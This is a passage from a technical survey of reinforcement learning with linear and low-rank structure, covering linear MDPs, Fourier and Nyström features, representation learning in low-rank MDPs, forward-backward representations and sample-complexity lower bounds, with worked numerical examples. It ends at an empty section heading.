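The agent knows φ but not μ or θ. For each next state s′, μ(s′) is another list of d numbers, which may be negative, so μ has infinitely many unknowns if there are infinitely many states. In the notation of factored linear models, φ(s,a) is the row of D^a for state s, and K turns a value function V into the d sums Σ μ(s′)V(s′).

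The action values of every policy are then linear in the features. Substituting both conditions into the definition of Q^π gives

Q^π(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ + γ Σ φ(s,a)·μ(s′)V^π(s′) = φ(s,a)·w, with w = θ + γ Σ μ(s′)V^π(s′).

The vector w depends on the policy but not on the state or action, so d numbers determine all the action values.

The four states whose transition rows have the recipes (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8) can use these recipes as features. If states 1 and 2 have rewards of 1 and 0, the second condition requires rewards of 0.5 and 0.2 for states 3 and 4. At γ = 0.9, the first two states have values of 4.80 and 3.64, and applying the recipes to these gives 4.22 for state 3 and 3.87 for state 4. If state 4 had a reward of 1 instead, the rewards would no longer be linear in the two features, but adding the reward itself as a third feature would fix this.

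The derivation works for any function, not just V^π, so every function's expected value at the next state is linear in φ. Learning algorithms need this stronger property. In *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) design algorithms that, with high probability, return exactly the same policy when run again on fresh data. They note that linear action values alone are not enough, because exploration produces value estimates outside the linear class.

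Every finite MDP is linear if each state-action pair has its own feature, so the assumption helps only when the number of features, d, is small. The amount of data needed then depends on d and not on the number of states. *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features* (Yang and Wang, 2019) studies an agent that can query a simulator. It assumes that the problem has anchor pairs, a few state-action pairs whose features can be mixed with non-negative weights to give all the others, as states 1 and 2 do in the example. Finding an ε-optimal policy then takes on the order of d/(ε²(1 − γ)³) samples, and no method can use fewer, up to logarithmic factors. With 50 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, this is 200,000 samples, ignoring constants.

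Without a simulator, the agent also has to explore. Jin and colleagues consider episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm fits action values by least squares and adds a bonus in feature directions that the data have rarely covered. Over T steps, it loses at most on the order of √(d³H³T) in total reward. With ten features and 20-step episodes, the average loss per episode falls to a tenth of the maximum return after about 40 million episodes, again ignoring constants. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives a later algorithm that attains the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. The paper's original version contained an error, which a later revision fixes with a technique from other researchers.

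### Features from random noise

Few control problems come with a known factorisation. Ren, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Nonlinear Control via Finite-dimensional Spectral Dynamic Embedding*, derive one from the random disturbances in the system. Suppose the next state is f(s,a) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each direction, where f is a known function and need not be linear. The probability density of s′ is then proportional to

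exp(−‖s′ − f(s,a)‖² / (2σ²)).

This is a Gaussian kernel, and a classical theorem of Bochner writes it as an average of waves. For any points x and y,

exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)) = average over ω of [cos(ω·x) cos(ω·y) + sin(ω·x) sin(ω·y)],

where the frequencies ω follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1/σ. With x = f(s,a) and y = s′, every term is a function of the state and action times a function of the next state. The problem is therefore a linear MDP with infinitely many features, two for each frequency, plus the reward.

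Drawing m frequencies at random and averaging over them gives a finite model. In one dimension with σ = 1, the kernel at distance 1 is 0.607, and the typical error is 0.045 with 100 frequencies and 0.0045 with 10,000. At distance 5, the true kernel is about 0.000004, but the typical error with 100 frequencies is 0.07, so the truncated model assigns this distance a negative value almost half the time. These negative values make the truncated model a pseudo-MDP, even though the exact factorisation describes a true MDP.

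Nyström features are an alternative. The method samples some states, computes the kernel between every pair, and builds features from the leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. This concentrates the features where the kernel varies most.

Ren and colleagues' method, spectral dynamics embedding control, uses the features to represent action values and never plans with the truncated transition probabilities. In each round, it samples transitions from the known dynamics under the current policy, fits the policy's action values by least squares, and shifts the policy towards actions with higher values. Because it samples states and actions in proportion to how often the policy visits them, the exact version of the fitting step is a contraction even though the truncated model is not an MDP.

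Their theorem bounds the loss of the best policy found during the run. The bound consists of a term that shrinks as the number of policy updates grows, plus the following two errors, both multiplied by a coverage coefficient.

| Source of error | Random features | Nyström features |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation to m features | 1/((1 − γ)³√m) | at most 1/((1 − γ)³m) |
| Fitting with n samples | m³/((1 − γ)²√n) | m³/((1 − γ)²√n) |

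Halving the truncation error takes four times as many random features but only twice as many Nyström features. The Nyström rate requires the kernel's eigenvalues to fall almost exponentially. More features also make the fit harder. To keep the second error from growing, n must increase 4,096-fold when m quadruples and 64-fold when m doubles. The second error is also divided by quantities that measure how independently the features vary. One of these, the smallest eigenvalue of the features' second-moment matrix, cannot rise as features are added.

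At γ = 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − γ)³ is 1,000. Ignoring constants, the truncation error is then about 11 with 8,192 random features and about 0.12 with the same number of Nyström features. The error with random features is larger than 10, the most any policy can earn when rewards are at most 1.

### Control experiments

In their experiments, Ren and colleagues replaced the least-squares method from their analysis with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and used the features to represent its action values. They compared it with three established controllers: iterative LQR, which repeatedly approximates the dynamics by a linear system; a Koopman-based controller, which learns coordinates in which the dynamics are nearly linear; and a controller that controls the system's energy. The scores below are for tasks with random disturbances and are negative costs, averaged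 over four runs for the learned methods.

| Task | Features | Random | Nyström | Best established controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 512 | −252 | −246 | −1,050 |
| Balancing two linked rods | 4,096 | −3.9 | −3.9 | −16.6 |
| Hovering a drone in two dimensions | 4,096 | −7.4 | −4.4 | −340 |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 8,192 | −211 | −207 | −694 |

The paper reports iterative LQR's score on the noisy drone task as +753.7, presumably omitting a minus sign. Without noise, the new method did clearly better on the pendulum and the cart, about equally well on the linked rods, and worse than iterative LQR on the drone (−2.3 against −1.0). The noiseless tasks have no exact factorisation, because the Gaussian kernel shrinks to a single point.

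More features improved the results on the noisy drone, and Nyström features were consistently better than random ones, as the theory predicts. But the comparison omits Soft Actor-Critic without the features, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the features.

*Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with a related kind of Fourier feature on simulated robots. The features raised the average final score from 4,994 to 6,152 on HalfCheetah, a running task, and from 2,081 to 2,701 on Ant, a four-legged walker. On Reacher, where an arm moves to a target, the score fell from −4.81 to −5.75. Each method had only four runs, and the gain on Ant is about as large as the variation between runs. The features seem to help on some tasks, but much less than one might expect from the comparison with established controllers.

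### How many features are enough?

Huang and colleagues extend the Fourier construction beyond Gaussian noise. They assume that the states fill a bounded region of D-dimensional space and that the density of the next state is bounded, has more than D continuous derivatives, and fades smoothly to zero at the edge of the region. With high probability, about ζ⁻² random features are then enough to approximate the density to within ζ for every state, action and next state.

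A density error of ζ at every point adds up to a total probability error of ζ times the region's volume. In a three-dimensional cube with sides of length 10, a density error of 0.01 adds up to 10, while the total probability is only 1. A useful model of a large region therefore needs a much smaller ζ, which requires many more features.

The theorem also does not yet provide a guarantee about policies. Huang and colleagues prove that their learning algorithm finds a near-optimal policy when the transitions factor exactly, and leave the approximate case to future work. Their proof also requires every candidate model to be a proper MDP, and a truncated Fourier sum may not be one.

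Such a guarantee exists when the features are known. Suppose that, for every state and action, the true transition probabilities are within ζ of linear ones in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event. Jin and colleagues prove that this error adds at most about ζdHT to the total loss over T steps. The bound is about ζdH per step, and it does not shrink as the agent collects more data. With d = 10 features, episodes of H = 20 steps and ζ = 0.001, it is 0.2 per step, or 4 out of a possible 20 per episode.

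The penalty per episode is ζdH². The loss from planning in a fixed model with the same error is at most about 2ζ/(1 − γ)², which has the same dependence on the horizon but no factor of d. The factor of d comes from learning the weights and exploring with features that do not fit exactly.

To test whether the features are adequate before relying on such guarantees, Steier recommends collecting data with a random policy, fitting value functions by regularised least squares, and checking how far they violate the Bellman equation on held-out data. If the violations grow with the horizon, the features are inadequate.

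### A small matrix error can remove the only good route

Jin and colleagues measure the error in the worst row of the transition table. Methods that compress the whole table usually minimise the sum of squared errors over all entries instead, which can be small even if the model leaves out what the agent needs.

Suppose there are 50 states with two actions each, so the transition table has 100 rows. In 97 rows, the action leads to a common state that gives a reward of 0.1 at every step forever. The other three rows, for one action in a start state and both actions in a goal state, lead to the goal, which gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. All other rewards are zero, and γ is 0.9. The common state is worth 1 and the goal is worth 10, so in the start state the action that leads to the goal is worth 9 and the other action is worth 0.9.

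The table has rank 2 because it has only two distinct rows. Each row contains a single 1, so the squared entries sum to 100. The best rank-1 approximation in squared error keeps the 97 rows that lead to the common state and replaces the other three with zeros, losing only 3 percent of that total.

In this model, K extracts the value of the common state, and planning computes that value exactly. But the route to the goal leads nowhere in the model and has value 0, so the agent takes the other action and loses 8.1 of a possible 9. Keeping the other pattern instead gives the opposite result.

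| Rows the model keeps | Squared entries lost | Score of the route to the goal | Score of the other action | Loss from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 97 that lead to the common state | 3% | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| The three that lead to the goal | 97% | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The second model gets almost every transition wrong but still gives an optimal policy. In every state except the start, both actions give the same reward and lead to the same next state, so either action is optimal there.

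The policy bound for factored linear models reveals the problem in the first model. At V*, the deleted rows predict a next value of 0 instead of 10. Since K uses only the common state, where the model is exact, ε1 is 9 for each of the two distances and the bound is 18. People often choose the rank from the singular values, but here these are 9.8 and 1.7, a gap that makes a rank of 1 look reasonable.

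Weighting each row by how often the optimal policy visits it would help. An agent that follows this policy from the start uses only rows that lead to the goal, so a rank-1 fit with these weights would keep those rows. As with Van Roy's weights for aggregation, the weights depend on the policy that planning in the model is supposed to find.

Requiring the model's entries to be probabilities does not solve the problem either. If the rows of a rank-1 table each sum to one, they are all the same. Fitting such a table by maximum likelihood to equal amounts of data from each row gives every action a 97 percent chance of reaching the common state and a 3 percent chance of reaching the goal. The two actions in the start state then tie, and the agent may pick either one. Adding a second feature makes the model exact in this example.

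### Learning the features

The approaches so far require a known φ. *FLAMBE* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) studies low-rank MDPs, in which the transition probabilities have the form φ(s,a)·μ(s′) but the agent knows neither factor. The paper notes that several groups had used this model under other names, including the factored linear models of Yao and colleagues and Barreto's stochastic factorisation.

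A stochastic factorisation can need many more dimensions than a factorisation that allows negative numbers. Both of its factors must consist of probabilities, so each dimension acts as an artificial state. Agarwal and colleagues show that for every even number n, there is an MDP whose rank is on the order of n² but whose stochastic factorisation needs a number of artificial states exponential in n. In the earlier four-state example, allowing negative numbers reduced the dimension only from four to three.

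Low rank alone does not make learning easy. Suppose an agent starts in a random one of M states and picks one of two actions. One action leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with a reward of 0, and the good action varies arbitrarily from state to state. There are only two possible next states, so the transition table has rank 2. But trying an action in one state teaches the agent nothing about the other states. Agarwal and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that runs for at most M/2 episodes, there is a problem of this kind on which it has at least a one in eight chance of returning a policy whose expected reward is at least 1/8 below the best possible.

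The agent therefore needs prior knowledge about which features are plausible. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the true φ and μ belong to two known families of candidate functions, such as neural networks of a given design. The amount of data the agent needs then grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, not with the number of states.

Their algorithm, FLAMBE, has to solve two problems at once, because good features require varied data and collecting varied data requires good features. It repeats three steps:

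1. Collect transitions with the current exploration policy, taking a random action at the step under study.
2. Choose the φ and μ that give the observed transitions the highest likelihood.
3. Plan in the fitted model to find policies that reach feature directions the earlier ones did not cover, and add them to the exploration policy.

Exploration ends when no policy in the fitted model can reach a new direction. The final model is then accurate on average over the states and actions that any policy visits. For any function V with values between 0 and 1, some weighted sum of the learned features predicts the expected value of V at the next state, with an average error of at most ε under any policy. FLAMBE explores without using rewards, so one can specify rewards later and plan without collecting more data.

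### The difficult computations

FLAMBE's guarantee requires on the order of H²²A⁹d⁷/ε¹⁰ episodes, where A is the number of actions and ε is the error of the model. Halving ε multiplies this number by 1,024. Later methods have much smaller exponents, though their ε is the loss of the policy. The last column below evaluates each formula for 20 steps (H), ten features (d), four actions (A) and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

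| Method | Episodes needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FLAMBE (2020) | H²²A⁹d⁷/ε¹⁰ | 10⁵¹ |
| Rep-UCB (2021) | H⁷A²d⁴/ε² | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| VoX (2023) | H⁶A²d¹⁴/ε² | 10²⁵ |
| Opt-AC (2026) | H⁵A²d³/ε² | 5 × 10¹² |

The best known lower bound, HdA/ε², is 80,000 in this example. Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap is unavoidable.

The formulas give the number of episodes needed, but not the amount of computation. FLAMBE assumes that the agent can find the most likely model exactly and sample next states from it, and both steps can be hard when the models are neural networks. Some earlier methods needed less data in theory but had to go through every candidate function.

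Mhammedi, Block and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs*, avoid fitting μ. Their algorithm, VoX, searches for features that can predict the next value of every function in a test family. It alternates this search with finding a small set of exploration policies whose average features span those that other policies can produce. They describe VoX as computationally efficient if one can solve the feature search, in which each test function is chosen because the current features predict its next value poorly.

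Huang and colleagues compare such steps by how accurately each requires solving ordinary regression problems. Evaluating a fixed policy in a learned model is the easiest, because the problem is smooth and convex. Finding the best policy involves a maximum over actions at every step, and the best known method requires the regression error to shrink exponentially with the horizon. To get the action values right to within τ with 20 steps and four actions, the error can be at most about 10⁻²⁴ times τ². Searching over all models that fit the data well, and finding the best policy among them, is harder still. Huang and colleagues put an earlier version of VoX in this last group. These comparisons are based on the best known methods, so a faster one could exist for the harder steps.

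Their own algorithm, Opt-AC, needs only policy evaluation. It fits a model by maximum likelihood, adds a bonus for unfamiliar feature directions, and works backwards from the last step. At each step the later part of the policy is already fixed, so the agent evaluates it and picks the action with the highest score. Evaluating a policy to within the same τ requires regressions accurate only to about τ²/H². Each round of fitting a model and building a policy takes at most H(H − 1)/2 regressions, or 190 for 20 steps. The approach still assumes that the computer can solve the model-fitting problem, which theory does not guarantee for neural networks. Using regression for the evaluations also requires being able to simulate the learned model from a distribution that covers the states the optimal policy would visit.

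*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adds constraints, such as a limit on collisions, that the policy must satisfy on average. Its bounds on the total lost reward and the total constraint violation over N rounds both grow like N^(3/4), compared with N^(1/2) when the features are known. Halving the bound on the average loss per round therefore takes 16 times as many rounds, instead of four times as many with known features. The guarantee holds only if the true features are among the candidates. It does not cover the method used in the experiments, which replaces the worst-case feature search with a simpler method that learns to recognise the next state.

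### Factoring long-run visits

A factored linear model describes one step, and a planner must work out the long-run consequences again whenever the rewards change. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, instead factor the consequences themselves. For a policy π, let M^π(s,a,s′,a′) be the expected discounted number of visits to s′ and a′ after starting with a in s. The action values are then a weighted sum of the rewards:

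Q^π(s,a) = Σ M^π(s,a,s′,a′) r(s′,a′).

A forward-backward representation approximates M^π by the product of a forward factor F and a backward factor B. In a finite problem, and leaving out the weighting by the data distribution, it has the form

M^π(s,a,s′,a′) ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s′,a′), for the policy π_z that takes the action with the largest F(s,a,z)·z in each state.

The vector z has d entries, and each z defines its own policy π_z. For a new reward function r, one computes z = Σ r(s′,a′)B(s′,a′) and follows π_z without planning. If the factorisation is exact, F(s,a,z)·z is the true action value of π_z. Since π_z takes the action with the highest value, its action values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, so π_z is optimal. To reach a target while avoiding certain states, one can set z to the target's B vector minus a multiple of the B vectors of those states.

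In a finite problem, an exact factorisation of M^π needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. As a matrix over these pairs, M^π is the inverse of I − γP^π, where P^π contains the transition probabilities between pairs under π. M^π therefore has full rank, even when the transition table has rank 1. This agrees with Touati and Ollivier's result that exact factors exist when d is at least roughly the number of state-action pairs. The high rank comes from including the visit at step zero, which only picks out the current reward. A factored linear model keeps that reward outside the product, while a low-dimensional forward-backward representation has to approximate it. In Touati and Ollivier's experiments, such representations preserved long-range behaviour but blurred rewards between nearby states.

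With approximate factors, Touati and Ollivier prove that the policy loses at most

3ε‖r‖ / (1 − γ),

where ε is the error in the visit density, averaged over the data distribution, in the worst starting pair. The predicted action values of π_z are then off by at most ε‖r‖, so each choice costs at most 2ε‖r‖, and the cost can recur at every step. At γ = 0.9 with rewards of at most 1, losing no more than 1 out of a possible 10 requires an ε of about 0.033. The average visit density is 10, so the relative error can be only about 0.3 percent.

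The problem of the deleted route also arises here. In the 50-state example, 97 of the 100 rows of M^π have most of their discounted visits in the common state, so a one-dimensional fit with equal weights would again largely ignore the goal. Touati and Ollivier note that the method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero, so it would treat the reward at the goal as almost zero. They suggest using more dimensions or, if we know which aspects of the state can affect the reward, training B on those aspects alone. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, they trained B only on the player's position.

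Tests of the method in 2021 covered mazes, Ms. Pac-Man with screen images as input, and a simulated robot arm that reaches for targets. About 100 dimensions were enough for navigation, and the results compared well with those of methods designed only for reaching goals. The agent could also pursue other kinds of reward without further training. But the method does not solve exploration, and it may do worse on a particular task than an agent trained for it.

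Training is difficult partly because F describes the visits of policies that F itself defines. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) removes this circularity by learning the factors for the policy that collected the data, then deriving new policies from them. These factors predict what happens if the agent takes one action and then returns to the data-collecting policy. Choosing the action with the highest predicted value improves on that policy but may not be optimal, even if the factors are exact.

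## Is it enough for the value function alone to be linear or low-rank?

A planner uses transition probabilities only to compute values, so one could leave the transitions uncompressed and compress the values directly, either as a weighted sum of known features or as a low-rank table. This assumes less about the problem, but it also gives a learner less structure to use.

### Three assumptions of decreasing strength

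Let φ(s,a) be a known list of d features. From strongest to weakest, one can assume that

- transitions and rewards are linear in φ, which makes the problem a linear MDP;
- the action values of every policy are linear in φ, so Q^π(s,a) = φ(s,a)·w^π;
- only the optimal action values are linear in φ, so Q*(s,a) = φ(s,a)·w*.

Each assumption implies the next, but the reverse is not true. Suppose the rover earns 1 at every step, whatever it does. Every policy then has value 10 in every state, and a single constant feature represents all action values. But the transitions are not linear in that feature, because staying and moving lead to different places.

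With the rover's original rewards, suppose the only feature is Q*. Its values are 8.6 for staying in the shade, 9 for leaving the shade, 10 for staying in the sun and 8.1 for leaving the sun. The optimal values are linear in this feature, with a weight of 1. The policy that always stays put has values of 5, 9, 10 and 4.5, in the same order, which are not a multiple of the feature.

The rover with constant rewards is a typical example of how the two stronger assumptions differ. Weisz, György and Szepesvári proved in 2023 that they differ only because of states where all actions have nearly equal values under any policy. If the agent follows a fixed rule in those states, the problem becomes a linear MDP. An agent can therefore learn from a polynomial number of episodes when every policy's values are linear, although their algorithm takes too much computation to be practical.

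### One fixed policy

Parr and colleagues proved in 2008 that, when the policy is fixed, fitting a linear value function directly gives the same weights as fitting a linear model and solving for the values inside it. Suppose each state s has features φ(s). The direct method finds weights w such that V(s) = φ(s)·w stays the same after one update under the policy and a least-squares fit to the result. The model-based method fits a small model, with weights b that predict the reward and a matrix F that predicts the next features from the current ones, and then solves for w in this model.

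The reason is that regression is linear. Regressing "reward plus γ times next value" on the features gives b for the reward part and γFw for the rest, so both methods solve

w = b + γFw.

The two methods therefore make the same mistakes. Suppose there are two states, each gives a reward of 1, and both lead to state 2. At γ = 0.9, the true value of each state is 10. Let the only feature be the state number. With equal amounts of data from the two states, least squares gives b = 0.6 and F = 1.2, so w = 0.6/(1 − 1.08) = −7.5. Both methods then assign values of −7.5 to state 1 and −15 to state 2. If all the data come from state 2, where the process spends its time, then b = 0.5, F = 1 and w = 5, so state 1 gets a value of 5 and state 2 gets the correct value of 10.

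The model is still useful for diagnosing the failure. One update changes V by the error in the predicted reward plus γ times the w-weighted error in the predicted next features. In state 1 of the example with equal data, these two terms are 0.4 and −5.4. Nearly all of the error comes from predicting the feature's next value from its current one, so a better feature for the reward would help little.

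### Linear action models

The equivalence does not settle how to choose actions. F describes what happens under one policy, and it changes when the policy changes. Yao and Szepesvári (2012) instead fit a separate reward predictor b^a and matrix F^a for each action, which they call a linear action model. It gives action a in state s the score

φ(s)·b^a + γφ(s)F^a w.

To evaluate a new policy, for each state in the data, the planner looks up the action the policy would take and uses that action's model to predict the reward and the next features. It then solves for w, improves the policy and repeats, all from one batch of data. On three benchmark problems in 2012, the method was competitive with least-squares policy iteration. Yao and colleagues later generalised this idea with factored linear models.

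A model that predicts features can only predict values that are linear in those features, and choosing the best action tends to make values nonlinear. For example, if a state is a position x between −1 and 1, and two actions have scores x and −x, the value of the better action is |x|. The best linear approximation is the constant 0.5, which is off by 0.5 at both ends and in the middle.

### A good approximation that is hard to find

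Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that features that approximate a policy's values well are not enough for sample-efficient learning, even if the approximation is good for every policy, there are only two actions, and the agent knows all the transitions.

The problem is a binary tree. The agent starts at the root and goes left or right at each level, and exactly one leaf gives a reward of 1. With 30 levels there are about 537 million leaves. The agent sees the reward of one leaf per trajectory, so without further information it has to try about half the leaves on average.

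The features come from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which implies that a space of moderate dimension can contain an enormous number of unit vectors that are almost at right angles to one another. About 16,000 dimensions are enough for 537 million vectors whose inner products are at most 0.1 in absolute value. Each node at a level gets its own vector. Under any policy, at most one node per level has a nonzero value, because only one lies on the path to the reward. If the weights are that node's vector times its value, the linear prediction is exact at that node and off by at most 0.1 at the level's other nodes.

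So good weights exist, and an agent that had them would go straight to the reward. But the weights are the vector of the rewarding node, so the agent has to find the reward to learn them. The features can be random vectors, which contain no information about where the reward is. In general, Du and colleagues show that when the approximation error is of order √(H/d) or larger, where H is the number of steps, the number of trajectories the agent needs can grow exponentially with H.

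The same lower bound holds for transitions that are nearly linear entry by entry. This is consistent with Jin and colleagues' guarantee for approximately linear MDPs, which assumes a bound on the total error in each row, not just on the error in each entry. It is also consistent with the policy bounds for factored linear models, because those take the rewards and both factors as given, while the difficulty in the tree is learning the rewards.

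Features that represent the optimal policy exactly can be just as unhelpful. Suppose a single feature is +1 for going left and −1 for going right. The sign of one weight at each level then specifies the correct move, but the agent has to guess 29 signs correctly in a row before it sees any reward. One expert demonstration would reveal them all. Du and colleagues prove that an agent can need exponentially many trajectories even when the features always separate the optimal action from the others by a clear margin.

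### Accepting an error √d times larger

Two replies show that the answer depends heavily on the size of the error. Both reduce the question to choosing once among many actions whose rewards are within ε of a linear function of d features.

Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, explain the result by how informative the features are. With enough features, even random ones approximate any reward function of this type, so when d is large, a small error is little evidence that the features contain information about the rewards. With few features, a small error is possible only if they do. In their analysis, finding the rewarding action can be hard when ε√d is at least √(8 ln k), where k is the number of actions. If ε√d is at most 0.01, an agent finds an action within 0.25 of the best after a number of trials that depends on d and ε but not on k. In the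 tree, ε√d is about 12.7, which is in the hard range.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, give an explicit method. The agent measures the rewards of a few well-chosen actions, fits a linear function to them and picks the action with the highest prediction. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the measured rewards, so it can magnify their deviations from linearity by at most the sum of the weights' absolute values. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, a classical result on the design of experiments, the agent can choose the measurements so that this sum is about √d for every action. After about 4d log log d + 16 measurements, the reward of the chosen action is at most slightly more than 2ε(1 + √(2d)) below the best.

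Suppose there are 1,000 features and ε is 0.001. About 7,750 measurements guarantee a loss of no more than about 0.09, however many actions there are. To get a loss below 0.002, the agent needs at least 2 × 10¹³ measurements with some features.

Ordinary regression does not have this problem because it only has to predict well on average over data like its training data, not for whichever action looks best.

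Lattimore and colleagues extend the method to many steps, assuming that the values of every policy are within ε of linear. They also assume a simulator that the agent can start from any state and action. The agent runs its current policy from a few chosen starting pairs, averages the returns, extends the estimates to all other pairs by regression, and switches to the greedy policy. After enough rounds, its loss is of order

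ε√d / (1 − γ)²

in the worst state, from a number of samples of order d/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), up to logarithmic factors. The constants matter here. With 50 features and γ = 0.9, the constants in their proof guarantee a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 10 only if ε is about 0.00005 or less. They believe that the factor 1/(1 − γ)² cannot be improved. The bound for planning in a known factored linear model has only one factor of 1/(1 − γ).

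### Exactly linear optimal values

The tree example depends on approximation error. Wen and Van Roy (2013) showed that if the optimal values are exactly linear and nothing in the problem is random, an agent can learn while acting suboptimally in at most d episodes. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that a little randomness makes the problem hard again, even with a simulator that answers queries about any state and action.

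In this construction, one secret action is the best choice in every state. Taking it gives a reward at once and ends the game. Before the last level, any other action gives no reward and leads to a smaller version of the same game, in which repeating an earlier action also ends the game without a reward. At the last level, the other actions sometimes give a reward, at random and very rarely. The features are again almost perpendicular vectors, one for each action, so there can be exponentially many actions in d dimensions. The construction scales them from level to level so that Q* stays exactly linear.

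A planner can find the secret action in two ways. It can try the actions one by one, which takes exponentially many queries, or it can go to the last level and estimate the average rewards of other actions, which depend on the secret one. At the start, the secret action is better than all others by at least 0.25, but the differences between actions shrink at every level. If the inner products between vectors are at most 0.1, each level scales the features down by a factor of 4.5, or about 3.4 million over ten levels, so the differences at the last level are too small to distinguish from noise.

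Any planner that guarantees a loss below about 0.07 therefore needs a number of queries exponential in d or H, whichever gives the smaller number. With discounting, the bound is exponential in d. Planning is still feasible when the horizon is short. Weisz and colleagues show that least-squares value iteration finds a policy within δ of optimal with on the order of H⁵d^(H+1)/δ² queries. For ten features and δ = 0.1, this is about 3 million queries when H is 2 and 3 × 10²⁹ when H is 20, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

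Weisz, Szepesvári and György proved in 2021 that an exponential lower bound holds once the number of actions is of the order of d^(1/4) or H^(1/2), whichever is smaller. This removes most of the objection to the number of actions in the earlier construction.

Another possible objection is that the differences between actions become tiny at the lower levels. A fixed minimum gap between the best action and the rest makes the problem tractable with a simulator, but Wang, Wang and Kakade proved in 2021 that the gap isn't enough without one. The Windows on Theory notes on a lecture by Kakade, *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), present the two lower bounds together as the reason reinforcement learning has no simple counterpart to linear regression.

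| What is linear | Access | Number of actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy's values, with an error of order √(H/d) | known transitions, unknown rewards | 2 | exponentially many trajectories (Du and colleagues) |
| Rewards of a single decision, with error ε | free choice of action | any | loss of order ε√d after few trials (Van Roy and Dong; Lattimore and colleagues) |
| Every policy's values, with error ε | simulator | any | loss of order ε√d/(1 − γ)² from polynomially many samples (Lattimore and colleagues) |
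| Optimal values, exactly | simulator | exponential in d | exponentially many queries (Weisz and colleagues) |

### Low-rank tables of action values

The other way to compress values needs no features. It assumes that the table of action values, with a row for each state and a column for each action, has a low rank d. With 10,000 states, 1,000 actions and rank 5, about 55,000 well-placed entries determine all 10 million.

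Having a linear or low-rank value function is a different property from those discussed so far. The rover's optimal values are linear in one feature, but its table of values, with rows (8.6, 9) and (8.1, 10), has full rank whether or not the sun's actions are listed in reverse. A problem can also have rank-1 transitions and a full-rank table of values. If every action in every state leads to the same next state, the table is the immediate rewards plus a constant, and the rewards can be anything.

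Planning with such a table works backwards from the last step. The planner picks a few anchor states and anchor actions, and uses a simulator to estimate the values of all actions in the anchor states and of the anchor actions in all states. It fills in the rest by matrix completion, takes the best action in each row and moves one step back. For a 2-by-2 table of rank 1, the rule for a missing entry is

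Q(2,2) = Q(1,2) × Q(2,1) / Q(1,1).

*Overcoming the Long Horizon Barrier for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Sam, Chen and Yu, 2023) shows how this can fail when the horizon is long. In its example, Q(1,1) is 1/4 and Q(1,2) is 1/2 at every step between the first and the last, so the rule doubles Q(2,1) and any error in it. The doubled error carries into Q(2,1) one step earlier, where the rule doubles it again. After 20 steps, an error of one in a million has grown to about one. To choose correctly at the start, the learner needs on the order of 4^H samples of the final reward, or about 10¹² for H = 20.

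In this example, however, the learner isn't allowed to query the missing entry. The reward there at the second step is either 3/8 or −3/8, so a single query would reveal which. The lower bound therefore applies to methods that rely on matrix completion for that entry, and it doesn't show that problems with a low-rank Q* are hard in themselves. A possible remedy is to observe the actions that matter instead of inferring their values.

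Sam and colleagues prove that any one of three additional assumptions removes the exponential growth: a minimum gap between the best action and the rest, low-rank value tables for all near-optimal policies, or transitions and rewards that are themselves low-rank in how they relate states to actions. With a minimum gap, the planner can identify the best action exactly at each step and estimate the values at earlier steps from complete runs of the policy, so errors no longer build up. If the value tables are only within ξ of rank d, the error in the action values increases by order H²ξ. For H = 20 steps and ξ = 0.001, this is about 0.4, ignoring constants.

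With low-rank transitions and rewards, the number of samples is of order d³(S + A)H⁵/ε², compared with SAH³/ε² for learning the full table. The low-rank bound is therefore smaller only if SA/(S + A) is larger than about d³H². At rank 5 and 20 steps, this threshold is 50,000. If there are as many actions as states, that means more than about 100,000 of each. In the problem with 10,000 states and 1,000 actions, the low-rank bound is about 55 times larger than the full-table bound. These are upper bounds, and the low-rank method may do much better in practice.

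Completion also requires the information to be spread across the table. If only one entry in 10 million differs from zero, the table has rank 1, but a small sample will almost certainly miss that entry. Earlier methods either assumed that good anchors were already known or chose them at random, which works only if no small group of rows or columns carries most of the information. *Model-free Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning via Leveraged Entry-wise Matrix Estimation* (Stojanovic, Jedra and Proutiere, 2024) relaxes this condition. Its algorithm uses half its samples to find which rows and columns are informative, then concentrates on those. It needs only a limit on how far the largest entry exceeds the typical one.

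The algorithm evaluates one policy at a time, so it requires low-rank, well-behaved tables for all deterministic policies, but not for the arbitrary functions that value iteration might produce. The number of samples it needs grows as (S + A)/ε², the best possible dependence on S, A and ε. Its dependence on the horizon is 1/(1 − γ)⁸, or 10⁸ at γ = 0.9, which is much worse than the 1/(1 − γ)³ for the full table. Stojanovic and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic problems.

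### Closure under the Bellman update

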